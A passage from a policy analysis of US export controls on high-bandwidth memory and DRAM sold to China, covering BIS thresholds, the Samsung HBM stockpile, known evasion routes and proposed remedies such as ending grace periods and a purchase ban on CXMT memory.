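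Design services are a more serious gap. Companies such as Alchip and Global Unichip, both Taiwanese, turn a customer's plan for a chip into a layout that a foundry can manufacture, and often place the order as well. The foundry may then deal with a familiar Taiwanese company rather than the client who will receive the chips. Alchip used to do this kind of work for Phytium, a Chinese designer that the United States put on the Entity List in 2021, though Phytium was an open customer.

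Requiring a licence for the design work itself would subject the client to a check before anyone made a mask. Most of the cost would fall on the design-service companies, and foundries would lose only the orders that failed the check. But the requirement would also cover much ordinary engineering, and Taiwan is better placed than Washington to inspect the contracts. A narrower rule would make the service company name its client to the foundry, and would apply the approved-or-authorised test to that client instead of to the company that placed the order. BIS could add this when it revises the rule after the comment period. Of the possible extensions, this one most directly addresses how Huawei got its dies, and honest customers would lose little.

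## Which memory is already controlled, and where are the gaps?

The United States has two sets of controls on memory. One requires a licence to sell HBM to Chinese companies. The other limits the tools, services and software that Chinese factories can buy if they make "advanced-node" DRAM. The new DDR5 chips that Samsung makes in South Korea count as advanced-node DRAM, but Samsung can sell them to a Chinese laptop maker without a licence.

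### How BIS defines HBM

BIS added HBM to the control list in December 2024 as 3A090.c. Until then, as Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* pointed out, US controls on AI hardware had concentrated on processors. The threshold in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) is a "memory bandwidth density" of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre:

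memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the stack ÷ area of the stack

An HBM3 stack moves 819 gigabytes per second and takes up about 121 square millimetres, so its bandwidth density is about 6.8 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. The table compares it with other memory, using approximate dimensions from manufacturers.

| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density | Sale to a company in China |
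|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR7 graphics memory | 128 | 168 | 0.8 | Outside 3A090.c |
| HBM2, standard speed | 256 | 92 | 2.8 | Licence, unless the HBM exception applies |
| HBM2E | 410 | 110 | 3.7 | Licence, normally refused |
| HBM3 | 819 | 121 | 6.8 | Licence, normally refused |

Every HBM stack in production in 2024 exceeded the threshold, while the fastest graphics memory is well below it. BIS based the threshold on bandwidth density because a limit on bandwidth alone would have let designers use more, smaller stacks at little extra cost. The entry also covers memory that does not follow the industry's HBM standards, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the control by making a custom product.

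The controls cover HBM2E, which is above the threshold and too fast for the exception that BIS made for older HBM. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues wrongly described the controls as covering only memory more advanced than HBM2E.

### Sales by Korean manufacturers

Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explained that Korean HBM comes under the advanced computing version of the foreign direct product rule. South Korea's trade ministry accepted this reading the day after the announcement, according to KBS World's *Hàn Quốc ứng phó với biện pháp kiểm soát xuất khẩu chíp*. The ministry expected a limited effect, partly because Korean companies could switch to exporting in ways that complied with US rules.

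The licence requirement for HBM covers fewer destinations than the one for AI chips. A manufacturer needs a licence to send HBM to a restricted country, or to a buyer elsewhere that it knows has its headquarters or parent company in one. BIS presumes it will refuse applications for Chinese companies and approve those for American and allied companies with plants in China.

The licence table that BIS published in January 2025 applied a worldwide requirement to all of entry 3A090 "except 3A090.a", the paragraph for the most powerful AI chips. Read literally, that row required a licence for HBM everywhere but left out Nvidia's best processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) corrected the error in February.

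### The exception for older HBM

BIS created a licence exception for HBM with a memory bandwidth density below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre. Most HBM2 qualifies, but the fastest versions slightly exceed the limit.

1. The designer has to buy the stacks directly from Samsung, because the exception does not cover sales to distributors.
2. Samsung ships them straight to the packaging plant. The finished chip must stay below the AI chip thresholds.
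3. If the plant's owner is American or from a close US partner, the plant confirms in writing that it packaged the stacks and sent the chips to the designer.
4. If the plant's owner is Chinese, the plant has to send the finished chips back to Samsung, which counts the stacks before passing the chips on.

If more than 1% of the stacks are missing, Samsung has to find out why before it ships anything more to the designer or the plant. If it cannot, it has 60 days to report to BIS. Companies on the Entity List, such as Huawei, cannot use the exception.

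A separate temporary licence lets companies send HBM to China for manufacturing if the finished product is for customers elsewhere or is an ordinary product such as consumer electronics. Under the December 2024 text, that licence expires on 31 December 2026.

### HBM inside a finished chip

Paragraph 3A090.c covers HBM stacks sold on their own. Once a packaging firm mounts them beside a processor, BIS classifies the whole chip by the processor's performance. BIS considered the existing controls on finished chips sufficient, and under this approach ordinary products that contain HBM avoid a second set of rules.

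The performance thresholds don't cover memory, so Nvidia's H20 could carry fast HBM that Samsung could not have sold separately to the same Chinese customers. Licensed sales add far more HBM. If the nearly 900,000 AI chips that Washington approved for China in six months were all H200s, which have six stacks each, they would contain more than 5 million stacks.

BIS excludes mounted HBM from 3A090.c only if the "dominant function" of the whole chip is processing. HBM attached to a die that only controls the memory still counts as HBM.

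### "Advanced-node" DRAM

The controls on Chinese memory factories depend on what a factory makes. BIS has changed the test for DRAM twice.

| Date | A DRAM chip is "advanced-node" if it has |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less |
| December 2024 | a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres, or more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre |
| January 2025 | a memory cell smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres, or more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die |

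Half-pitch is half the distance between one line of the memory array and the next. BIS dropped it as a test in December 2024 because manufacturers could fit in more memory by making cells more compact or stacking dies, neither of which changes the half-pitch. The old test also missed HBM.

The December figures came from an industry roadmap. A textbook DRAM cell, which stores one bit, takes up six squares whose sides are one half-pitch long. At 18 nanometres that gives:

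6 × 0.018² ≈ 0.0019 square micrometres

BIS then found that real 18-nanometre factories make larger cells than this model predicts, so the December test had missed some of them. The January figure of 0.0026 square micrometres matches a cell of eight 18-nanometre squares instead of six, although BIS cited only production data to justify it. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes both the December and January thresholds.

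The January correction affected CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker. TechInsights measured CXMT's 16-gigabit DDR5 die at about 67 square millimetres, a density of 0.24 gigabits per square millimetre. That is below the December limit but above the January one. BIS called the January change a clarification, but acknowledged that it covered factories the December definition had left out.

The limit on through-silicon vias is aimed at HBM. Samsung's HBM2 dies had more than 5,000 each, while most ordinary DRAM dies have none. A factory that makes HBM dies on an old process with large cells therefore still falls under the definition.

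Making advanced-node DRAM in a restricted country has four consequences for a factory:

- Suppliers need a licence to send it almost anything under US jurisdiction, if they know what it makes.
- Americans need a licence to support its production, for example by servicing equipment.
- Foreign-made chipmaking tools can come under US rules even if the factory's owner is not on the Entity List. BIS exempts tools from Japan, the Netherlands and some other allies.
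- Suppliers need a licence for design software if they know that a customer will use it for an advanced-node chip to be made in a restricted country.

None of these restricts the sale of memory. BIS wrote the definition for the parts of the regulations that cover jurisdiction, end uses and end users, and the product controls are elsewhere. HBM is the only type of memory subject to both sets of controls, which probably explains some of the confusion.

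BIS also controls tools that meet certain specifications, regardless of where in a restricted country they are going. The December 2024 rule added machines that etch through-silicon vias at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometres a minute and with less than 2% variation. Patel and colleagues reported that CXMT could still buy leading equipment for this step from Japanese suppliers.

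### The stockpile

BIS announced the HBM control on 2 December 2024 but did not require exporters to comply until 31 December. According to AI Frontiers, Washington had already been signalling the control for nine months. Patel and colleagues wrote that Samsung had failed to enter the supply chain for Western AI chips and sold its HBM to Chinese customers who passed it on to Huawei.

The original estimate is from SemiAnalysis, where Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that Samsung had sold 11.4 million HBM stacks directly to China, including 7 million in the month before the compliance date, and that all suppliers together had sold 13 million. AI Frontiers attributed all 13 million to Samsung, apparently including other suppliers' stacks. The research institute Epoch AI also starts from 13 million. All three accounts appear to rely on the same count, so their agreement is only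 weak evidence that it is correct.

The total is plausible, but the December figure of 7 million stacks needs explaining. At eight dies each, those stacks would take 56 million dies, or roughly 120,000 wafers at about 460 good HBM2E dies per wafer. Industry forecasts put Samsung's entire HBM capacity at the end of 2024 at about 130,000 wafers a month. Samsung was also supplying other customers, so it must have shipped much of the 7 million from stock or counted orders made over several months.

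The estimate that the stockpile was enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910C chips leaves out packaging losses and also assumes that Huawei got every stack. Epoch AI assumed that Huawei received 80% of the stacks and that 80% of packaged chips worked. On those assumptions the stockpile was enough for about 1 million:

13 million × 0.8 = 10.4 million stacks for Huawei

10.4 million ÷ 8 × 0.8 ≈ 1.04 million chips

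Epoch AI estimated that by the end of 2025 Huawei had made about 300,000 of its 910B chips, with four HBM stacks each, and 610,000 of its 910C chips. Allowing for failures, those chips would have used 7.6 million stacks and left 2.8 million, enough for another 280,000 of the 910C. Patel and colleagues had expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025 and Epoch AI expected this during 2026, but a difference of a few months is small for estimates this uncertain.

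Patel and colleagues also reported that, during trade talks, Beijing asked Washington to relax the HBM controls but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. If the report is right, Chinese officials considered memory the more urgent shortage.

### HBM on simple processors

In April 2025 Patel and colleagues described a way of getting HBM into China after the control took effect. They wrote that CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's HBM distributor in Greater China, supplied HBM2E to Faraday, a Taiwanese company that designs chips for other companies. The packaging firm SPIL mounted the memory beside a cheap 16-nanometre die, and Faraday shipped the result to China, where buyers could remove the memory. Patel and colleagues suspected that weak, low-temperature solder made removal easy.

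They called the shipments "technically allowed" because the finished chips were below the performance thresholds. The dominant-function condition makes that doubtful. In September the same research firm described the processors as non-functional. If so, processing could not have been the package's dominant function, and the package should have counted as HBM and needed a licence. If the processors did work, the exporter had a better argument, unless it knew that the buyer wanted only the memory.

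Evidence for the scale of this trade is thin. SemiAnalysis pointed to a sharp rise in CoAsia's revenue in early 2025. Epoch AI treated the two companies' unusual revenue as sales of restricted HBM and converted it into memory at an assumed $15 a gigabyte. It estimated that the 2025 sales supplied enough memory for roughly 150,000 910C chips, or about 1.5 million 16-gigabyte stacks allowing for packaging losses. Epoch AI called the estimate "highly uncertain and speculative". Revenue can rise for other reasons, and Epoch AI assumed newer memory than the HBM2E that SemiAnalysis described. Even if the figure is right, the trade was only about a ninth the size of the stockpile.

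SemiAnalysis alerted the authorities in January 2025 and later published its findings. It believes the trade then stopped, because the companies' revenue returned to normal. This evidence is also indirect, and other companies could use the same method.

The foundry rules do not prevent it. A Taiwanese design company can qualify as an authorised designer and then truthfully state that a simple 16-nanometre die is below the AI chip thresholds. The company could also use a 28-nanometre die, which the foundry presumption does not cover.

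### Warning packaging firms

AI Frontiers proposes a warning in the form of a BIS "red flag". It would be cheap to issue, and a packaging firm that had read it could no longer claim ignorance after using unusually weak solder.

A warning that mentions only solder would be easy to avoid, because a workshop can remove memory from a normal package with more effort. BIS could add a comparison of memory with computing power:

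| Chip | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | TPP | Bandwidth per unit of TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 3,350 | 15,800 | 0.2 |
| Nvidia H20 | 4,000 | 2,370 | 1.7 |
| Invented die with one HBM2E stack | 410 | 50 | 8.2 |

A very high ratio should prompt questions but not automatically block the sale, because some programmable chips for network equipment also combine fast memory with little computing power. The packaging firm can calculate the ratio from the number of stacks and the designer's performance figure. Designers who lie usually understate performance, but that would raise the ratio and make the order look more suspicious.

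AI Frontiers also supports whistleblower rewards paid out of penalties, as the proposed Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would provide. Rewards may be more useful than guidance against this kind of evasion. Outside analysts noticed the 2025 shipments in company accounts, but an engineer at the packaging plant would have known about the solder from the start.

### Ending the grace period

The case for an immediate ban is strong. Without the 7 million stacks from the last month, the stockpile would have been 6 million. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for 750,000 910C chips instead of 1.6 million. The real reduction would have been smaller, because buyers who expected an immediate ban would have ordered more during the nine months of rumours.

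The remedy comes too late for HBM, but it would matter for any new control, especially on equipment. BIS can act quickly. A provision it added in the January 2025 rule confirms that it can tell an individual company that its foreign-made goods need a licence. It can do so orally and follow up in writing within two working days. Three companies make almost all of the world's HBM, so three letters would have covered nearly the whole market in December 2024.

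A rule can take effect immediately without stranding goods at sea. BIS exempted shipments from its January 2025 rule if they were already on a carrier on the compliance date, and gave them about a month to arrive. It could have done the same for HBM without allowing new orders. The remaining drawback is diplomatic, since allied governments would have less time to prepare their companies. AI Frontiers accepts that drawback, and speed seems worth more than a month of consultation for a product that buyers can store for years.

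### Tools for hybrid bonding

Hybrid bonding joins the copper pads of two dies directly, while today's HBM uses tiny solder bumps between the layers. Besides the bonding machines, AI Frontiers wants to restrict tools that check the alignment of layers and cut dies cleanly from a wafer. Epoch AI found that the main bonding and alignment tools were outside the export controls:

| Step | Suppliers named by Epoch AI | Controlled? |
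|---|---|---|
| Etching through-silicon vias | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam's tools only |
| Filling the vias with metal | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Bonding one wafer to another | EV Group | No |
| Hybrid bonding of dies to a wafer | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Checking alignment and defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

Controlling hybrid bonding tools would have little effect on Chinese HBM production in the next few years. HBM2E and HBM3 do not need hybrid bonding, and the HBM4 standard allows thicker stacks, which has helped manufacturers postpone adopting it. The control would matter more for later memory and for Huawei's plan to stack processor dies, a technique Epoch AI expects to reach the Ascend line in 2030.

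Waiting to control hybrid bonders until they are essential would repeat the mistake of 2024. Besi, the leading maker of machines for die-to-wafer hybrid bonding, made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter. Those figures include other machines, so they show rising Chinese demand but don't prove that China is stockpiling hybrid bonders. The Chinese equipment maker Naura presented its own hybrid bonder in March 2026.

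The United States has the most leverage over alignment tools because KLA and Onto, which make them, are American. Bonding machines also come from Besi, which is Dutch, and EV Group, which is Austrian, so a ban on Applied Materials alone would mostly move orders to Europe. The United States could start with the alignment tools while it negotiates over the bonding machines.

### Blacklisting packaging firms

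Putting Huawei's packaging partners on the Entity List could also slow China's own HBM production. Patel and colleagues reported that the Chinese packaging firms JCET and Tongfu were building capacity to make through-silicon vias and stack CXMT's dies. Controls on CXMT's own factories therefore might not cover the steps that turn ordinary DRAM into HBM.

Listing has two weaknesses. It restricts exports from the United States, but many of the tools these firms need come from Japanese and European suppliers, which US rules often exempt. It also applies only to the named company as long as BIS keeps its rule on majority-owned subsidiaries suspended, and large packaging groups have many subsidiaries. Listing Tongfu would affect AMD too, because Tongfu packages AMD processors in plants the two companies own jointly.

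Controlling the activity would fit the problem better. BIS already counts a DRAM die with more than 3,000 vias as advanced-node. It could also count any plant in China that makes those vias or stacks those dies as an advanced-node factory, whoever owns it. American suppliers would then need a licence to supply such a plant but could keep supplying Tongfu's ordinary packaging lines.

Putting CXMT itself on the Entity List would add more. BIS treats each building as a separate facility, so a supplier may be able to equip an older CXMT production line next to an advanced one. BIS warns suppliers about physically connected buildings, but a company can also move machines between unconnected ones. An Entity List entry covers every building, regardless of what the seller knows about each one. AI Frontiers reported that BIS left CXMT off the list in 2024 after Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo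 Electron, and apparently shelved the idea again in 2025 for diplomatic reasons.

### Front companies that buy HBM

None of these remedies deals with a buyer outside China that hides its Chinese owner. HBM makers have no equivalent of the approved-or-authorised test that foundries now apply to chip designers. The HBM control depends on what the manufacturer knows about the buyer, as the foundry controls did in the Sophgo case. The November rule's new control on data centres also excludes HBM, as National Law Review noted.

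A Malaysian front company could therefore order HBM3E without a licence if Samsung or its distributor believed the company's account of its ownership. The company would still need to have the memory packaged, but it could send the stacks to China, where packaging firms have the capacity.

BIS could close this gap by extending the foundry test to HBM buyers. This would probably cause little disruption, because Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet and most other large buyers are already on the approved list. Start-ups in countries such as Israel and Singapore would face the same wait for HBM that they now face for foundry orders, so BIS would need to decide both requests together.

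## Should sales of ordinary DRAM be controlled as well?

Almost nobody has publicly proposed controlling sales of ordinary DRAM. In *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to a Senate committee in June, Feith (2026) urged Congress to pass six bills, none of which restricts DRAM sales. They deal with AI chip sales, smuggling, remote access, chipmaking equipment, the copying of American AI models and Chinese machines in American factories. The proposals in AI Frontiers cover only HBM, the tools for making it and CXMT. Micron has pressed Congress for tighter limits on the equipment its Chinese rivals can buy, according to TrendForce's *Micron Reportedly Urges Tighter U.S. Chip Equipment Curbs on China* (2026). Those limits would hold back Micron's competitors without Micron losing any customers.

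Geopolitical Monitor's *US Export Controls and China's Good Enough AI Stack* comes closest to arguing for a sales control. It observes that a Chinese AI system that replaces American processors but still needs imported memory has only exchanged one choke point for another. It does not propose a control, so the case for one has to be assembled from arguments made for other purposes.

### AI chips that use ordinary DRAM

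Several AI products manage without HBM. The table compares four of them with Nvidia's H100, using the manufacturers' figures.

| Product | Memory type | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | HBM3 | 80 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 (server version) | GDDR7 | 96 | 1,600 |
| Cambricon MLU370-X8 | LPDDR5 | 48 | 614 |
| Baidu Kunlun 2 | GDDR6 | 32 | 512 |
| Huawei Atlas 300I Duo | LPDDR4X | 96 | 408 |

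The last three are Chinese designs, so a Chinese company that runs out of HBM would not be starting from nothing.

Bandwidth matters most while a language model is writing its answer. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. For a single user the speed cannot exceed:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ gigabytes read per token

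To generate each token, a chip must read all of a model's weights from memory, which is 70 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion weights stored at one byte each. The H100 can therefore generate at most about 48 tokens a second for a single user, the RTX PRO 6000 about 23, and the Huawei card about 6, which is roughly reading speed.

Newer models make ordinary DRAM more useful than these numbers suggest. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. At one byte per weight, it would need the HBM of nine H100s. A server with one processor and twelve channels of DDR5 can hold it in standard memory modules, and with a memory bandwidth of 460 gigabytes per second could generate about 12 tokens a second. This is slow, and a machine with HBM can serve many more people at once, but it works and the memory needs no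 licence.

The foundry rules already cover part of this route, because they apply to a Chinese designer's die regardless of which memory it is paired with. A DRAM control would add something only when SMIC makes the die, and then the designer could probably get its LPDDR from CXMT.

### DDR5 for servers

An AI server also needs ordinary DRAM for its main processors. Nvidia's DGX H100, a server with eight H100s, has 640 gigabytes of HBM and 2 terabytes of DDR5, more than three times as much. ChinaTalk's *Should the US Buy from CXMT?* points out that AI services also use server DDR5 when they process a user's prompt, before they begin to answer.

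If Washington could cut China off from foreign DDR5, would its AI servers go without? Probably not, because they need so little of what China makes itself. Suppose that all 805,000 Ascend chips that Huawei shipped in 2025, by SemiAnalysis's estimate, went into servers like Nvidia's, with 2 terabytes for every eight chips. That makes about 100,000 servers. Each needs 1,024 dies of 16 gigabits, or 1,280 with the extra ones that correct errors:

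100,000 × 1,280 = 128 million dies

All the DDR5 for a year of Huawei's AI servers would take up about three weeks of CXMT's ordinary DRAM production. About 970 of CXMT's 16-gigabit DDR5 dies fit on a wafer, so if three-quarters of them work, the servers would need about 176,000 wafers. ChinaTalk estimated that CXMT can process 300,000 wafers a month and uses about 240,000 of them for ordinary DRAM.

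The estimate is rough, and CXMT makes other types of DRAM on the same lines. But the estimate would have to be off by a factor of ten or more for a ban on foreign DDR5 to leave Chinese AI servers short of memory. Chinese AI companies can also outbid phone makers, so an embargo would cause shortages in phones before it affected AI.

### Loose dies for stacking

HBM is made of stacked DRAM dies, which are produced on the same machines as ordinary DRAM. ChinaTalk noted that a manufacturer can switch a production line from HBM dies back to ordinary ones by changing the masks. This raises the concern that China could import unstacked dies and stack them itself, especially as Chinese packaging firms are building the capacity to do so.

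Dies from a DDR5 module would be no use for this. The manufacturer makes the vertical connections while the wafer is still in the factory, and an HBM die has a much wider interface. A Chinese stacker would need dies designed for HBM, and the present list entry may not cover them. It measures bandwidth per square millimetre, with a threshold of 2 gigabytes per second. A single HBM3 memory die carries about a quarter of the stack's 1,024 data lines:

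256 × 6.4 ÷ 8 ≈ 205 gigabytes per second

205 ÷ 121 ≈ 1.7 gigabytes per second per square millimetre

An exporter could argue that one such die, sold separately, is below the threshold even though the finished stack is more than three times the threshold. BIS might reject that reading, and no such trade appears to be publicly known.

BIS could easily settle the question by adding to the product entry a test it already uses for factories, which treats any DRAM die with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias as advanced. Loose HBM dies would then need a licence, and nearly all phone, PC and server memory would be unaffected. Of the three arguments for controlling DRAM that is not yet HBM, this one supports the most precise rule.

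### The trouble with a threshold

DRAM is in almost everything with a processor. SEMI's *Demand-Driven Memory Chip Shortage and Recommended Federal Actions* (2026), a letter from the trade association for chipmakers and their suppliers, lists laptops, phones, cars, household appliances, medical devices, aircraft and weapons. A control would need a technical line that separates DRAM used for AI from DRAM used for everything else, and the HBM measure shows how hard that line would be to draw.

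| One memory chip | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR5, in servers and PCs | 4.8 | 110 | 0.04 |
| LPDDR5X, in phones | 68 | 174 | 0.4 |
| GDDR6, in graphics cards and consoles | 64 | 168 | 0.4 |
| GDDR7, in newer graphics cards | 128 | 168 | 0.8 |
| HBM2E, in AI chips | 410 | 110 | 3.7 |

Server DDR5 has the lowest bandwidth per chip because a server gets its bandwidth from hundreds of slow chips. Any per-chip limit high enough to spare phones would therefore also spare the DDR5 in AI servers. AI cards also use phone memory. Cambricon's card has 614 gigabytes per second of bandwidth, the same as twelve phones with fast LPDDR5 combined, and its memory differs from a phone's only in the number of chips.

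A density limit of perhaps 0.6 could single out GDDR7, but no other ordinary type of DRAM. CXMT mainly makes DDR and LPDDR, so Chinese buyers would find GDDR7 harder to replace than other types. But factories in China assemble graphics cards for the rest of the world and would need exemptions. Few Chinese AI chips are known to use GDDR7, though it might be worth controlling if more adopt it.

BIS could instead require a licence when the seller knows that the memory is for an AI data centre. The direct product rules for Huawei and Chinese supercomputers already cover ordinary DRAM in a similar way. If the rule applied to the whole market, it would depend on what distributors and module makers told Samsung about their customers, and many of them would not know what the memory was for. Server modules look different from PC modules, but banks use the same server modules as AI data centres, and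 a Chinese company can buy loose chips and make the modules itself.

Another option is to control processors by their memory bandwidth. In its January 2026 rule on AI chip sales to China, BIS defined "total DRAM bandwidth" to count all the memory a chip can reach, including GDDR and other memory outside the package. By this measure, a phone processor has less than 100 gigabytes per second and the H200 has 4,800. BIS could use a much lower limit, together with TPP, to catch AI processors that avoid HBM. It could not use the bandwidth limit alone, because gaming cards also have high bandwidth. Foundries and chip exporters, which already have to make similar checks, would enforce the limit, and memory sales would remain uncontrolled.

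### The 2026 shortage

Memory makers have been moving wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM for AI data centres. ChinaTalk estimated that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron now use about 40% of their capacity for HBM. Micron has said that HBM3E takes about three times as much wafer capacity as DDR5 for the same number of bits, so the move reduces the total supply of memory as well as the supply of ordinary DRAM.

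AI Frontiers put the rise in DRAM prices at 50% in the last quarter of 2025, and CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* reported that memory prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. Together, these increases would nearly triple the price. Counterpoint Research, quoted in The Wire China, said DRAM and storage chip prices rose more than sevenfold in the year to February, though that figure may reflect one-off purchases more than long-term contracts. Dell and HP raised their computer prices. ChinaTalk expects the worst of the shortage to be over by 2028, while CSIS described a broad expectation that it would continue well into the 2030s.

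During the shortage, a ban on DRAM sales to China would seem to cost suppliers little. In a normal year Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would lose Chinese revenue, but in 2026 they could sell the same chips elsewhere within days. The ban would also hurt Chinese buyers more than usual, because CXMT has no spare capacity. ChinaTalk reported that SMIC, the Chinese foundry, was already losing orders for logic chips because its customers could not get enough memory to finish their products.

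Those advantages would be temporary. Scarcity raises CXMT's income, and a ban would raise it further. The company's sales reached $7.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than eight times those of a year earlier, according to The Wire China, and 97% of its 2025 revenue came from mainland China and Hong Kong. A licence requirement would probably outlast the shortage, and when memory becomes plentiful again, the three foreign companies would be shut out of China, leaving the market to CXMT, their main Chinese competitor.

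Controls on ordinary DRAM would also affect American consumers. Lenovo, a Chinese company, is the world's largest PC maker and sells heavily in the United States, and much of the DRAM shipped to factories in China is exported again in phones and laptops. To avoid this, BIS would have to exempt memory for re-export and rely on others' reports of which devices it went into.

In a letter on 1 July 2026, SEMI told four members of the US cabinet that manufacturers were already responding to the shortage. It forecast that spending on DRAM equipment would rise by 29% in 2026, to $37 billion. SEMI warned that interventions that distort prices or capacity decisions could prolong the "demand downturn", although the letter was about a shortage. It asked for tax credits, faster permits and trade agreements that increase the supply of memory, and for "clear" and "targeted" trade rules.

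The letter does not mention a ban on DRAM sales to China, so it is only indirect evidence of how the industry would respond to one. SEMI also speaks for companies that would rather have subsidies than restrictions. Its point about capacity is still reasonable, because memory companies commit billions of dollars years ahead, and the possibility of losing the Chinese market would give them a reason to build less.

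### The conditions on the H200

Washington has already used an export rule to protect American buyers from a shortage, though of processors rather than DRAM. The January rule allows case-by-case review of H200 sales to China only if the applicant certifies that the sales will not delay any US customer's order for the applicant's own advanced chips for use in the United States. The applicant must also certify that the sales will not divert foundry capacity anywhere in the world that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.

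BIS also requires an independent American laboratory to test samples from each shipment before export, and the buyer must screen out military users. McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* cites estimates that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s in the United States. The cap on sales to China is half the US volume, so by those estimates it would be about 1 million.

The second certification covers foundry capacity, but there is no equivalent for memory. In January, Moolenaar raised this in a letter to the commerce secretary (House Select Committee on China, 2026). He praised the certifications but thought the DRAM shortage might make them impossible to satisfy, because the H200 and Nvidia's more advanced GB300 both use HBM3E. He therefore called any HBM3E that went to China an "opportunity cost" to American customers. He cited reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than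 2 million H200s, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock.

An H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM3E and each processor in a GB300 has 288, so two H200s use about as much memory as one of the newer chips. Of the 2 million H200s ordered, 700,000 were in stock with their memory already attached. The other 1.3 million would have used enough memory for about 640,000 of the newer processors, if HBM was limiting Nvidia's production. But Washington approved nearly 900,000 AI chips for China in the following months, far fewer than were ordered. If these were all H200s and Nvidia filled the licences from stock first, about 200,000 would have needed new memory, enough for roughly 100,000 of the newer processors. Moolenaar was right that there was a trade-off, but it turned out to be much smaller than the orders implied.

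Nvidia replied that it could fill all approved H200 orders without affecting other customers, according to The Business Times' *Memory shortage to hit Nvidia China approvals, US lawmaker says*. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, said the government would not approve a single licence if it applied the rule in good faith. McGuire also thought the supply certification would be hard to make credibly while HBM was scarce, but he doubted that the Commerce Department could ever prove that a certification was knowingly false.

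The condition on delays does not specify their cause, so a delay for lack of HBM should count. But the condition covers only the applicant's own customers. If Nvidia fills Chinese orders with HBM that AMD or Google would otherwise have bought, its certification is still true even though an American company has lost supply.

The dispute has since lost most of its urgency. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported that Nvidia said on 17 November it was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, after $2.4 billion of sales in the previous quarter. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. At a commonly quoted price of about $27,000, the quarter's sales would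 pay for fewer than 90,000 chips, so Nvidia must have sold most of the 600,000 earlier or not yet counted them as revenue. The waiting chips contain about 3.6 million unused stacks of HBM3E.

The certifications would work poorly for ordinary DRAM. Nvidia knows its American customers and how long they are waiting, but a memory maker sells through distributors to thousands of buyers. In a shortage, nearly every order delays another, so requiring the certifications would amount to a ban.

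### Stopping purchases from China

A ban on buying Chinese memory would have the opposite effect to an export control, because it would keep CXMT's DRAM from American customers and leave more of it for China.

The purchase ban that Moolenaar and Whitesides requested in July would cover memory for AI systems, data centres, federal computers and critical infrastructure, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (2026). They also asked BIS to tighten the restrictions on YMTC and to speed up a review of whether to put CXMT on the Entity List. Apple's interest in Chinese memory prompted the letter, but the proposed ban does not mention phones and might not stop Apple from using CXMT memory in iPhones.

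CXMT is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies and YMTC is on the Entity List, but Shilov noted that neither listing prevents American companies from buying their chips. A proposed procurement rule would bar federal buyers from purchasing products that contain chips from SMIC or Chinese memory makers starting 23 December 2027, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Plans to Ban Select Chinese Chips in Federal Procurement* (2026).

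Supporters of a purchase ban fear that subsidised Chinese producers will undercut their rivals in DRAM and then dominate the market, as happened with solar panels and steel. Moolenaar and Whitesides added that American companies dependent on CXMT might lobby to relax the equipment controls on it. The Wire China quoted Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California as saying that reliance on cheap Chinese memory "ends up eroding our industrial base".

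ChinaTalk opposed a ban. It estimated that access to CXMT could reduce the coming price increases by 5% to 15%, mostly because Apple or Dell could threaten to switch when bargaining with Samsung. CXMT has little spare capacity, so few of its chips would reach American products soon. CXMT might also put less effort into HBM if ordinary DRAM were more profitable. ChinaTalk conceded that American money and engineers would help CXMT improve, including in HBM.

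That concession weakens the argument about HBM, because CXMT needs both money and experience to make HBM well. The argument about bargaining is stronger, but it depends only on buyers having a credible option to buy. Phone and PC makers would keep that option under a ban limited to data centres and government systems, so a narrow ban looks easier to defend than a general one.

### Micron in China

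China has already restricted purchases from an American memory company, most likely in retaliation for US controls. In May 2023, its internet regulator announced that Micron's products had failed a security review and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. It published no details of the supposed flaws. Chinese officials did not call this retaliation, but the announcement came seven months after the first US controls on AI chips and five months after the listing of YMTC.

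Micron said that about half of its sales to customers based in mainland China and Hong Kong were at risk, or a low-double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue. It also refrained from selling HBM in China after the ban, according to people cited by the Taipei Times. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron planned to stop supplying server chips to data centres in China.

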